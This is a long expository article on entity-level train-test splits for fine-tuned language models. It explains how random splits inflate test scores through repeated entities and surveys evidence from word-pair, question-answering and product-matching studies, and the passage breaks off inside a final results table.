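# Entity-level train-test splits for fine-tuned language models: what they rule out and what they leave open

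## What a test on unseen entities is meant to show

An entity-level split divides a dataset into training and test data so that no entity has examples in both. An entity is a particular thing that examples are about, such as a person, place, company or product. Researchers use these splits because a language model can score well on a test just by having stored facts about the entities in it, and such a score is poor evidence of how the model will do on other entities.

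Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, for a particular task. A team that fine-tunes a model chooses its own examples and can check every one, but it usually gets the pretrained model from somebody else and often cannot look at the pretraining text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on natural language processing, notes that the training data of large models is often not public.

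To find out how well the fine-tuning worked, the team scores the model on a test set, which is a group of examples kept out of the fine-tuning. What the team can learn from the score depends on which examples it keeps out.

Suppose a team wants a model that answers short questions about people. The team lists 1,000 well-known people and writes five questions about each: country of birth, year of birth, occupation, native language and citizenship. That makes 5,000 examples, each a question with its answer. One of the people is Astrid Lindgren, the Swedish children's author.

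### Why a random split fails here

The simplest way to get a test set is to shuffle the 5,000 examples and set some aside. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, describe this as common practice and warn that it can put similar examples in both the training and test sets. A random split assigns each example independently of the rest. If 80% go to training, the most likely outcome for Lindgren's five questions is that four go to training and one to the test set.

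Suppose the test question asks for her country of birth. The model has not trained on that question, but it has trained on the facts that her native language is Swedish and that she was a Swedish citizen, so it can easily guess "Sweden". This is memorisation, in the sense of answering from stored information about particular training examples or entities. Elangovan and her co-authors give as the extreme case a lookup table that returns the stored answer for an exact match. Here the match is on the person instead of the question.

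How often does this happen? Let *p* be the share of examples that goes to training and *k* the number of examples an entity has. Take one test example. Its entity has *k* − 1 other examples, and each of them misses the training set with probability 1 − *p*. All of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). So the probability that the entity of a test example also appears in training is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

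| Examples per entity (*k*) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

With five questions per person and an 80% training share, the test set holds about 1,000 examples, and on average fewer than two of them concern a person who does not appear in the training set. The overlap grows with a larger training share or more questions per person, even though more questions would otherwise be desirable.

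Real datasets rarely have the same number of examples for every entity, so the average must be taken over examples, because entities with many examples supply most of the test set. If *k*ₑ is the number of examples for entity *e*, the expected share of overlapping test examples is the sum of *k*ₑ[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*ₑ − 1)] over all entities, divided by the total number of examples. If 500 people have one question each and another 500 have nine each, about 90% of the test examples overlap, even though half of the people have only one question and so cannot appear in both sets.

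The problem is older than today's language models. *Instantiation* (2018), which deals with pairs such as George Washington and President of the United States, notes that a naive random split can put the same members in both the training and test data even if no pair is repeated, so good results can hide a lack of generalisation. The problem also occurs outside text. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of medical data with several samples per patient. Measuring how a model does on new patients requires testing it on patients with no samples in the training data. The chapter warns that the library's convenience function for splitting data "cannot account for groups", so a team that uses the default gets a random split. How much repeated entities raise a score varies a good deal from task to task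 and has to be measured.

### What the entity-level split guarantees

The remedy is to shuffle the 1,000 people instead of the 5,000 examples. All the questions about 800 people go into the training set, and all the questions about the other 200 go into the test set. The two sets are as large as before, but the overlap falls from 99.8% to zero. The 200 are called held-out entities because they have no examples in the fine-tuning data, whether or not the pretraining text mentioned them.

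An entity-level split guarantees only that no fine-tuning example is about an entity in the test set, provided that the team has identified the entities correctly. Astrid Lindgren was born Astrid Ericsson, and if the entity list has those names as two people, the split may put one in the training set and the other in the test set, which breaks the guarantee. Treating two people with the same name as one is mostly harmless, because both go to the same side of the split and nothing leaks.

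A split also prevents overlap only in whatever the team chose to hold out. *KinyaMed* (2026) documents a corpus whose first version held out whole families of examples. Even so, all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that also occurred in training, and that phrase indicated the label. In the invented dataset, the five question wordings are the same for everyone, so all five occur on both sides of the entity-level split. This overlap is not a flaw in a test of new people, but the team should know about it.

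Researchers often describe what an entity-level split guarantees too broadly. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026), on models that help decide whether two records refer to the same business or person, separates entities to test whether models generalise to "previously unseen entities rather than recall memorized examples". Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) use an entity-level split in *IRC-Bench*, where a model must name a person, place or event from a reminiscence that never names it, and they also write of "entirely unseen entities". Both descriptions are correct if "unseen" means unseen in fine-tuning, but readers will tend to assume that the model didn't encounter the entities in pretraining either.

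### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose the fine-tuned model has no training example about Lindgren and still answers "Sweden". It could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

The model may have recalled pretraining text. Encyclopaedias, obituaries and publishers' pages all give Lindgren's country of birth, so a model pretrained on them may hold the fact before anyone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning then contributes elicitation, which means getting a model to produce knowledge it already holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created this situation with 100,000 invented people. They pretrained models on biographies of all of them, fine-tuned on questions about half, and tested on questions about the other half to measure whether a model could retrieve the stored facts. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't allow such control, but *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor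 of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) offers a hint. It found that success on unseen terms was concentrated where the model could sometimes produce the answer before fine-tuning.

Whether this kind of recall undermines a result depends on what the result is meant to show. Aperstein and her co-authors argue that, for models they only prompt, the presence of test entities in pretraining "is not a leak", because the task is to test knowledge of those entities. That seems fair for a benchmark of what models know about the world, but it would be a bad defence of a claim that fine-tuning had taught a model to deal with entities it had never met.

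Guessing from common answers needs no knowledge of Lindgren at all. If 300 of the 1,000 people were born in the United States, a model that always answers "United States" gets about 30% of the birth-country questions right. Fine-tuning is a good way to learn which answers are common, and the habit carries over to the held-out people undamaged, because they come from the same list. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, guessing the most frequent answer did well on the city where a person worked, since many of the invented people's employers were based in New York. (On year of birth it would do badly, which is one reason to look at the five questions separately.)

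A model may be able to guess the answer from the entity's name or from the wording of the question. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lindgren's birthplace, which a model may know or may guess by assuming that somebody with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. A model may also assume from the name alone that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. The paper also describes models that answer "London" after "Adam Doe was born in", whoever Adam Doe is, because the phrase and the city often appear together in the training data. Cues like these work even for people who do not exist. Saynova and her co-authors used made-up names to collect examples of them, because a model cannot have memorised facts about an invented person.

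Most teams hope the model applies a procedure it learned in fine-tuning. If each question came with a short biography, the model could learn to find the birthplace in the passage, and that skill would work for anyone with a biography. But the invented dataset includes no passages, and no procedure can extract 1907 from the question "In what year was Astrid Lindgren born?" alone. When a factual question comes without a passage, the information the procedure needs mostly comes from pretraining.

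Recall and a learned procedure can combine to produce an answer about an unseen entity. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent a random animal and fine-tuned models to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places, without telling them the rule. They then tested the models on held-out places such as Munich. A model that answers "crab" for Munich cannot have found the pairing in its pretraining text, because the assignment was random. It must have learned the link between European places and crabs in fine-tuning and applied it to what it knew about Munich from pretraining. The answer therefore depends on both recall and a learned procedure, and an entity-level split cannot show how much each contributed.

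An entity-level split rules out one explanation, that the model is recalling fine-tuning examples about the entity in question, but it blocks none of the four routes. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) held out verbs instead of people, in a task where a model has to tell metaphorical uses from literal ones. The model still did better than chance on the held-out verbs. The researchers wrote that memorisation in fine-tuning alone could not explain this, but that knowledge of the verbs from pretraining might, and they ran further tests.

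Two models could each give the correct country of birth for 120 of the 200 held-out people, or 60%, one by recalling it and the other by inferring it from the name. A further test could distinguish them by using 200 new people who appear in neither the fine-tuning data nor the pretraining text, such as people who became known only after pretraining ended. The accuracy of the model that relied on recall would drop to whatever it could get by guessing. The model that relied on names would stay near 60%, as long as the new names indicated country of birth as reliably as the old ones, but it would still be wrong about people whose names suggest a different country, such as someone born in Sweden with an Italian surname.

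### "Generalises" to what?

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from the training data in a stated respect, though people often don't say which. Hupkes and her co-authors observe that for decades researchers asked only that training and test data be different, and usually met this condition with a random split. Their review sorts generalisation tests into six types, including tests across languages, tasks and domains. They also classify tests by the stages of training and testing between which the data changes, and distinguish a change between fine-tuning and test data from a change between pretraining and test data. An entity-level split creates a change between fine-tuning and test data but does not affect how the test data differs from the pretraining data.

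The term "held out" is also ambiguous. In one dataset from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), each entity has six questions. For some entities, five questions go to training and the sixth to a validation set. For others, all six go to the test set. Both sets contain held-out questions, but only the test score measures how well the model answers questions about entities that had no questions in training.

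For the invented dataset, a team could claim that its model generalises to other questions about the 800 training people, to the same questions about other people, to other kinds of question, or to new entities. Each claim needs its own test set. To test a new kind of question, for instance, the team would have to exclude questions about occupation from training for everyone. The entity-level split tests only the claim about other people, and a single score on it combines results for people covered at length in the pretraining data with results for people barely mentioned there. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that one metric on a held-out test set is not enough to infer that a model generalises.

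"The model generalises" is an incomplete statement of the team's result. The team fine-tuned the model on 4,000 questions, five about each of 800 well-known people, then measured how often it correctly answered the same five questions about 200 other well-known people. The pretraining text probably described most of those 200 people.

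## How much repeated entities inflate test scores

Some of the earliest evidence came from classifiers that were given two words, such as "dog" and "animal", and had to judge whether the second was a category containing the first. In 2015 Levy and colleagues argued that the usual classifiers hardly compared the two words. A classifier learned that "animal" is usually a category and answered yes whenever it came second, whatever the first word was. They called this lexical memorisation. It raises test scores under a random split, because a word like "animal" occurs in many pairs and is likely to appear in both the training and test sets.

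Levy and colleagues proposed a lexical split, which is an entity-level split with words in place of entities: the training and test pairs have no words in common. In *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, Vu and Shwartz (2018) compared such a split with a random one on four datasets. They used small classifiers to name the relation between two words, such as category, part or attribute. The classifiers took word vectors as input. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises the contexts a word appears in. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and has a maximum of 100.

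| Dataset | Linear classifier, random split | Linear classifier, no shared words | Non-linear classifier, random split | Non-linear classifier, no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 83.8 | 70.6 | 94.0 | 63.0 |
| K&H+N | 95.4 | 74.0 | 98.6 | 82.0 |
| EVALution | 56.7 | 37.9 | 61.1 | 43.1 |
| ROOT09 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 87.3 | 76.8 |

Each figure is the best result from several basic set-ups, so the classifier can differ between columns. The drop ranges from zero to 31 points. On BLESS with a random split, a linear classifier given only the second word scored 84.4, slightly higher than the 83.8 scored by one given both words, which is what lexical memorisation would produce.

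ROOT09 is the exception by design. Its creators added false pairs by switching categories around, so "animal" also follows words like "apple", and remembering that "animal" is usually a category helps little. But the linear classifier's steady score of 66 is not evidence of skill, since a classifier given only the second word scored 68.5 on the random split. When Vu and Shwartz added features that multiply the two word vectors together, the linear classifier's score rose to 84.6 on the random split and 77.9 on the lexical one. Only the better classifier had a gap, so a small gap alone is not evidence that a model generalises to new words.

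How much repeated entities inflate scores also depends on the model's input. Yin and Roth (2018), in *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection*, trained a neural network on word pairs from WordNet, a database of English words. Without definitions, its F1 fell from .734 on a random split to .619 on a lexical split. When they also supplied a definition of each word, it fell only from .905 to .887. WordNet's definition of "cat" begins with "feline mammal", so a model given this definition has much less need to memorize which words are categories.

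### Facts memorised along with the entity

In the word-pair studies, a model remembered one thing about each word, but Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, found neural networks that had memorised whole lists of facts. The task was to split a long sentence into several short ones with the same meaning. The dataset had more than a million examples, but they came from only 5,544 distinct long sentences about 925 entities.

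A plain network scored up to 77.5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches reference sentences. The best earlier system with the same input had scored 48.9. Aharoni and Goldberg then read the output and noticed sentences that were true of the entity but had no basis in the input. Of the 1,693 predicted sentences, 1,645 (97.16%) appeared word for word in the training data.

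They confirmed the explanation with inputs that contained no facts. Given only the name "Alan Shepard", repeated three times, the network wrote that Alan Shepard is dead and that he was a test pilot. It had learned to recognise an entity and repeat facts about it from the training data.

In the original split, almost no long sentence appeared in both training and test sets. But different long sentences combined the same few facts, so about 99% of the short sentences in the test set also occurred in training. Aharoni and Goldberg made a new split in which each fact occurs on one side only, while every type of relation, such as "born in", still occurs in training. The plain networks' scores fell from about 76–77 BLEU to between 5 and 7. The score of their best network, which could also copy words from the input, fell from 87.5 to 25.0. Repeating the input sentence unchanged would have scored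 about 56 on either split.

This split separated facts rather than entities, and 25 of the 120 test entities still appeared in training. Not all of the drop came from losing memorized facts. The share of test vocabulary that occurred in training also fell, from 96% on the old split to 62% on the new one, and a network that cannot copy cannot write a name outside its vocabulary. These networks also had no pretraining. The 70-point drop shows that the high score had little to do with the ability to split sentences, but it is a poor guide to how much a pretrained model would lose.

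### Shared text without shared names

Elangovan and colleagues measured a large leak in which names played no part. The task in their protein dataset is to decide whether a sentence describes an interaction between two proteins. They replaced every protein name with a neutral label, but a sentence that mentions three proteins still yields one example for each pair, and these examples are identical except for the position of the labels. A random split scatters them across the training and test sets.

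When Elangovan and colleagues kept all examples from the same document on the same side of the train-test split, F1 for BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, fell 13.5 points, from 77.9 to 64.4. Two older network designs lost 13.0 and 13.8 points, so pretraining did not appear to reduce the drop.

Researchers found that overlap with training names made little difference when a fine-tuned model marked gene names in text. Of the 6,331 gene names in the test set, 2,308 also occurred in training. The model found 87.8% of the names that most resembled training names and 84.5% of those that least resembled them. Whether the surrounding text resembled the training text made more difference. The researchers suggested that a model which labels words in sequence relies heavily on context, and that a system built on a dictionary of names would have gained far more from the repetition.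 The number of repeated entities therefore does not by itself predict how much a score is inflated.

### Repeated questions and answers

By 2020 researchers were fine-tuning pretrained language models to answer factual questions without access to documents. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) checked how much of three popular test sets recurred in their training sets. All three test sets came from random splits, and none contained exact duplicate questions.

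| Dataset | Test questions that recur in training | Test answers that recur in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Software can find repeated answers, but a person has to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Annotators therefore compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. In a sample of 100 pairs judged to be repeats, 81 differed by only one or two words, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

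Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on questions repeated from training, new questions whose answer occurred in training, and new questions whose answer did not. The figures below are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. BART and the much larger T5-11B are fine-tuned language models that answer from memory. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages before answering. The nearest-neighbour systems find the most similar training question and return its answer.

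| System | All questions | Question recurs | Only the answer recurs | Neither recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, learned similarity | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, word matching | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than a system that only looks up answers from the training set. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, and BART answered 67.6% of them correctly, which accounts for about 22 of its 26.5 points, or roughly five-sixths of its score. That share is about two-thirds for T5-11B and a little under half for Fusion-in-Decoder. T5-11B had the highest score on repeated questions, so its size seems to have helped it memorise as well as generalise.

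T5-11B also correctly answered 9.4% of the questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. It had no documents to read, so that knowledge must have come almost entirely from pretraining. A little may have come from the development data, which researchers usually reserve for tuning, because T5-11B was also trained on that data and Lewis and colleagues did not check it for overlap with the test set.

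Lewis and colleagues sorted questions by their answers, not by the entities they ask about, so BART's 0.8% is not its score on an entity-level split. A question about a film can count as wholly new even if the training set has a different question about the same film.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which trains language models to recall facts, reports a second version of each test set with duplicates of training questions removed. This filtering reduced Natural Questions from 3,610 test questions to 3,300 and TriviaQA from 11,313 to 10,802. These reductions are far less than a third, but the study trained on only 10,000 questions from each dataset, so fewer test questions had a duplicate in the training data. Removing duplicates also leaves in place any test question that asks something else about an entity in the training data.

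### Repetition or difficulty?

Comparing seen and unseen items within one test set can mislead, because the unseen ones may simply be harder. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be scarce among the questions with no overlap. Their table supports this, since even Fusion-in-Decoder, which can look answers up, fell from 71.3 on seen questions to 34.5 on unseen ones.

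In *Padārtha* (2026), a study of entity recognition in Sanskrit, a fine-tuned Qwen model found 81.8% of the entities that occurred in the training set and 25.1% of those that didn't. A Gemma model that was only given a few examples in its prompt also had a gap, finding 59.3% of the first group and 26.5% of the second. Since Gemma wasn't fine-tuned on the training set, a good part of Qwen's gap probably arises because the second group is harder to recognise.

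*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes a way around this. The researchers randomly split the training sentences into two halves and trained a classifier on one. They then compared its accuracy on test words that appeared only in that half with its accuracy on test words that appeared only in the other half. Because the split is random, the two groups of words should be equally difficult, so any difference in accuracy comes from having trained on the word.

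The classifier's job was to identify parts of speech from the internal representations of a translation model. With fixed word vectors as input and 50 training sentences, a linear classifier was right about 98.5% of the words it had trained on and 74.3% of the others, a gap of 24 points. With 30,000 sentences the gap shrank to 5.4. When the input was instead the model's representation of each word in its sentence, the gap was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and vanished with 30,000. The task and the test data were the same throughout, so the inflation went from 24 points to zero purely through the choice of input and the amount of training data. (The method has a blind spot: very common words occur in both halves, so it cannot measure them.)

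For people, this would mean fine-tuning on a random half of them and testing on new questions about both halves. Few of the studies here used a similar design, and for most published gaps, nobody knows how much of the difference comes from difficulty.

### When a random split picks the wrong winner

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an audit from September 2026, found that inflation raises some scores more than others, which can change which method ranks first. The paper studies detectors that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. One of its datasets, ScientistQA, asks the model to choose between two scientists, and several questions concern the same person. For Llama, the main version has 1,077 questions in 335 groups of people, or about three per group. By the formula given earlier, if 80% of the questions were used for training, most test questions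 would share a person with a training question.

The paper compares two detectors. The perturbation detector, the paper's own method, removes words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two candidate answers changes. The hidden-state detector is a small neural network that takes the model's internal state as input. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A question is "known" if a separate check showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

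| Model and questions | Perturbation, people kept apart | Perturbation, random split | Hidden state, people kept apart | Hidden state, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known | .908 | .917 | .765 | .904 |
| Llama, all | .794 | .819 | .626 | .808 |
| Mistral, known | .824 | .846 | .681 | .867 |
| Mistral, all | .739 | .789 | .585 | .788 |
| Qwen, known | .861 | .887 | .713 | .863 |
| Qwen, all | .720 | .768 | .565 | .783 |

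On known questions for Llama, the two detectors look almost equally good under the random split, at .917 and .904. When no person appears in both the training and test sets, their scores differ by 14 points. For Mistral on known questions and Qwen on all questions, the random split ranks the hidden-state detector first, although it is clearly worse than the other detector on new people. For Qwen on all questions, its score on new people is not far above chance.

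The random split probably inflates scores because the internal state carries information about who the question concerns. If Qwen usually gets questions about a certain chemist right, a detector trained on some of them can predict success on the rest by recognising the chemist. The perturbation detector also uses some internal states, which may be why it gains a little from the random split.

Tong and colleagues point out that the two protocols also differed in how they tested the detectors. When they kept people apart, they divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. For the random split, they used a single held-out test set, and for the perturbation detector they averaged several such splits. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of entity overlap. But both detectors went through this change, and the perturbation detector gained only 1 to 5 points while the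 hidden-state detector gained 14 to 22, so the change in testing probably does not explain most of the hidden-state detector's gain.

The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The figure for Llama on known questions is .730 in the text but .765 in the table, and the text lists the Mistral and Qwen audits as not completed, although the table includes them. The hidden-state detector still gains more in every row.

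In a similar case outside language, *Refnd* (2026) tested how well models predict the potency of antimicrobial peptides. Under a random split, a neural network beat a linear model, with correlations of .664 and .599. Under the study's own splitting method, which keeps similar peptides on the same side of the split, the linear model was slightly better on average. A team that relied on the random split would have chosen the more complicated model without getting better predictions.

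### How large the effect is in recent models

Measurements on large fine-tuned language models are still scattered, and they disagree about as much as the older ones. *FictionalQA* (2025) is a dataset about invented events, which no pretraining text can have described. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on some of the events and held out the others. Correct answers rose from 633 to 899 on the training events and from 321 to 457 on the held-out events, about 42% in both cases, so having trained on an event gave the model no visible advantage. Simple word overlap between the two sets did not explain the improvement on held-out events. Perhaps the model learned what sort of answer the questions called for.

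*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) also found no clear benefit from overlap. Its medical questions each require a chain of facts. A trained language model answered 82.0% correctly when no fact in the chain had appeared in a training question, and 78.4% when three consecutive facts had appeared, though the second figure rests on only 1% of the test questions. The researchers deliberately let individual medical concepts recur, so questions with no shared facts may still share entities with the training set. The result is therefore good evidence that memorised chains of facts did not inflate the scores, but much weaker evidence about repeated entities.

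Looking up arbitrary codes is the opposite case. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* fine-tuned a model to give the identifiers of terms from a catalogue of gene functions. Of 379 held-out terms that the model had got wrong beforehand, it gave the right identifier for only 5.8% after fine-tuning. A term's name offers hardly any clue to its identifier, so the model has almost nothing to generalise from. If a dataset had several differently worded questions about each term, the same model could get a nearly perfect score on a random split and a score near zero on an entity-level split.

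The drop in score also depends on which part of an example is new. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (2025) tested a fine-tuned Phi-4 model that identifies roles in a described situation, such as the buyer in a purchase. The model's F1 was 7.7 points below its overall level on types of situation missing from training, and 27.0 points below on roles missing from training. The researchers explain that many roles occur in several types of situation, so a new type often contains familiar roles. Situation types and roles are categories, not entities, but a dataset about people could behave the same way if the held-out people shared most of their employers and home towns with the people in training.

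The size of the inflation depends on the method and the task. It tends to be large when the model can identify the entity and a stored fact about it is enough to answer the question. It tends to be small when the input contains the answer, as with Yin and Roth's definitions, or when the context is enough to determine it, as with gene names. Neither rule is reliable enough to replace a measurement. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that removing repeated items lowered a fine-tuned model's score by 3.4 points and a nearest-neighbour system's by 8.6, and concluded that "there is no single inflation figure to subtract from a published result". Finding the entity-level score therefore requires running the model again on a split that keeps the entities apart.

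## Deciding what to hold out

An entity-level split is the right test only if people will use the model on entities that its fine-tuning data did not cover. For example, two companies might each fine-tune a model to decide whether two shop listings describe the same product. The first is a price-comparison site that keeps receiving listings for products it has never handled, so it needs to know how the model does on products with no training examples. The second is a manufacturer that tracks the prices of its own 300 products. It needs to know how the model does on new listings for those products, so a test on other companies' products would be of little use to it.

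A team choosing a split should first write down the claim it wants to make about the model. It should then name what will be new each time somebody uses the model, such as the product, the shop, the wording of the request or the year. Finally, it should hold that thing out of the training set and keep the test set otherwise as similar as possible to the training set. A log of past requests helps a great deal with the second step, because the team can count how many requests concern entities in the training data.

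The table lists the main options. Most of the examples adapt the invented dataset of five questions about each of 1,000 people.

| Held out | What the score describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The same questions about other people | All five questions about Astrid Lindgren go to the test set |
| Answers | Answers that were never correct in training | The test set asks for the birth country of people born in Sweden, and "Sweden" is never a training answer |
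| Entity pairs | Other combinations of the same entities | Training compares Lindgren with Turing and Curie with Jobs; the test compares Lindgren with Curie |
| Question wordings | The same question in other words | Training asks "In what country was she born?"; the test asks for "her country of birth" |
| Relations | Other kinds of fact | No training question concerns citizenship |
| Categories | Other kinds of entity | Training covers writers and scientists; the test covers athletes |
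| Sources | Text from elsewhere | Training biographies come from an encyclopaedia; test biographies come from newspaper obituaries |
| Time periods | Later data | Training records end in 2025; test records date from 2026 |

A category can be as broad as a subject area. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) tests models within and across two such areas, products and scholarly works.

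A team can test several claims with one fine-tuning run. Suppose it holds out 200 of the 1,000 people and the citizenship question. The model trains on four questions about each of 800 people, or 3,200 examples. That leaves 800 test examples with held-out people and trained questions, 800 with trained people and the held-out question, and 200 where both are held out. The training set is a fifth smaller than with an entity-level split alone, and the citizenship scores cover only one relation. The model could also often guess a trained person's citizenship from the birth country it saw in training.

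### One dataset held out three ways

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues held out entities, question wordings and relations in turn from the same dataset. Their model reads a sentence and a question about an entity, then marks the words that answer the question or reports that the sentence has no answer. For example, if the sentence describes Steve Jobs as a businessman and inventor, the model should mark those words when asked what he did for a living. The dataset covers 120 relations, such as occupation and spouse, with about ten question wordings for each.

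Levy and colleagues trained versions of the model that differ in how the query identifies the relation. One gets only a code number, such as R17. Another gets the relation's name, such as "educated at". The others get an ordinary question, with either one fixed wording or several.

| What the model gets | F1, held-out entities | F1, held-out relations |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Relation's name | 89.6 | 33.4 |
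| One question wording | 75.8 | 33.9 |
| Several question wordings | 89.4 | 39.6 |

For the entity test, Levy and colleagues split the data by entity, so that Alan Turing, for example, was in the training set and Steve Jobs was in the test set. The model with code numbers and the model with several wordings scored within a point of each other. Training includes so many examples marked with each code that the model learns what the code stands for and can apply it to anyone.

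The relation test used ten different divisions of the relations, each with 84 for training, 12 for development and 24 for testing. A held-out relation's code number is new to the model and contains no clue to the relation's meaning, while a model trained on questions can at least use the question's wording. The entity-level test showed no sign of this 35-point difference, and a team that relied on it might well have chosen code numbers because they are simpler.

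A score of 39.6 doesn't show what the model learned about relations. Levy and colleagues examined 60 answerable questions and found that the type of answer was often the most useful clue. The model got 73% right when many relations share the answer type, such as a date for a "when" question, but only 18% when the type is specific to one relation, such as a singer's voice type. Each group has only about 15 questions, but the results suggest that part of the score comes from picking out the only date or place in a sentence.

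Of the three tests, the wording test best isolates the effect of what was held out. Levy and colleagues held out one wording of each relation's question and measured an F1 of 83.1 on the held-out wordings. When they replaced those wordings with ones from training in the same test examples, F1 was 86.6. Since nothing else changed, the 3.5-point difference is due to the unfamiliar wording. The entity and relation tests use different examples, so their scores also reflect how hard those examples are. The entity test also changes the text, because each sentence comes from the entity's own Wikipedia article.

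These were small networks that started from pretrained word vectors, and a current language model would probably do far better on held-out relations. The study's design is still worth copying.

### Pairs with one familiar member

Many tasks concern two entities at once. Call an entity familiar if it has examples in the fine-tuning data. A test pair can then have two familiar members, one or none. If a team holds out a share *q* of the entities at random, and the pairs combine entities at random, the expected shares are

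(1 − *q*)² with both familiar, 2*q*(1 − *q*) with one familiar, and *q*² with neither.

With *q* = 0.2, these are 64%, 32% and 4%. A strict entity-level split trains on the 64%, tests on the 4% and discards the mixed 32%. Keeping the mixed pairs as a second test set is usually better, because they may be the most common case in practice. For example, a system that sorts words into categories will be given many unfamiliar animal names but rarely an unfamiliar word for "animal". When the two members of a pair have different roles, as here, the team should also score the two kinds of mixed pair separately.

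In matching tasks, two listings match only if they describe the same product, so a mixed pair, with one familiar product and one unfamiliar one, is always a non-match. A model could get these pairs right just by detecting that one product is familiar and the other isn't. F1 is also useless on mixed pairs alone, since it depends on finding matches and these pairs contain none. The team should report how often the model wrongly calls a mixed pair a match.

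### Held-out products in WDC Products

*WDC Products* (Peeters, Der and Bizer, 2023) is a product-matching benchmark with three test sets, in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the products are held out of training. It contains 11,715 offers for 2,162 products, collected from 3,259 online shops. No offer appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so even the test set with no held-out products uses new offers. To make the other two test sets, Peeters and colleagues replaced half or all of the 500 test products with products that have no training offers. The training data stays the same, so a team can fine-tune once and score the model on all three.

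The F1 scores below are for systems trained on 6,000 pairs, with at least half of the products chosen to have close lookalikes in the set. The first four systems build on pretrained language models.

| System | All products familiar | Half held out | All held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-SupCon | 81.9 | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Ditto | 79.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| RoBERTa | 78.6 | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| HierGAT | 75.2 | 73.3 | 68.7 |
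| Word co-occurrence | 58.1 | 46.0 | 29.7 |
| Magellan | 35.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 |

R-SupCon scores best on familiar products but worst of the four language-model systems on held-out ones. In its first stage of training, it learns to place offers for the same product close together in its internal representation. Peeters and colleagues conclude that the resulting clusters help little in telling other products apart. On held-out products, more than half of the pairs that R-SupCon labeled as matches were offers for different products.

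Some of the drop could come from harder products. Familiar products are drawn from those with at least seven offers each, and held-out products from those with two to six, so the held-out products are probably more obscure. But Magellan, which compares the two offers field by field with standard similarity measures, does about equally well on both. That suggests the held-out pairs are not much harder to compare, although Magellan performs so poorly overall that this is weak evidence.

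Later studies have used the benchmark for different claims. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tests whether product matchers written by AI agents transfer to other products, so it uses the test set with no familiar products. *BEACON* (2026) uses all three shares and also divides the products by domain. *SC-Block* (2023) builds on the half-and-half set as a compromise. This compromise is reasonable if about half of the products in use will be familiar. Otherwise, the single score describes a mix of familiar and unfamiliar products that won't occur in use.

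### Recent fine-tuned models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the same benchmark with all test products held out. They compared three designs. A bi-encoder represents each record separately, then compares the two representations. A cross-encoder reads both records together and passes the result to a newly trained classifier. A generative matcher also reads both together, but generates the word "yes" or "no". The table gives F1 for the 8-billion-parameter models and, for comparison, GPT-4.1-mini without fine-tuning.

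| Model | Held-out products, few lookalikes | Held-out products, many lookalikes | Unfamiliar record layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 76.2 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
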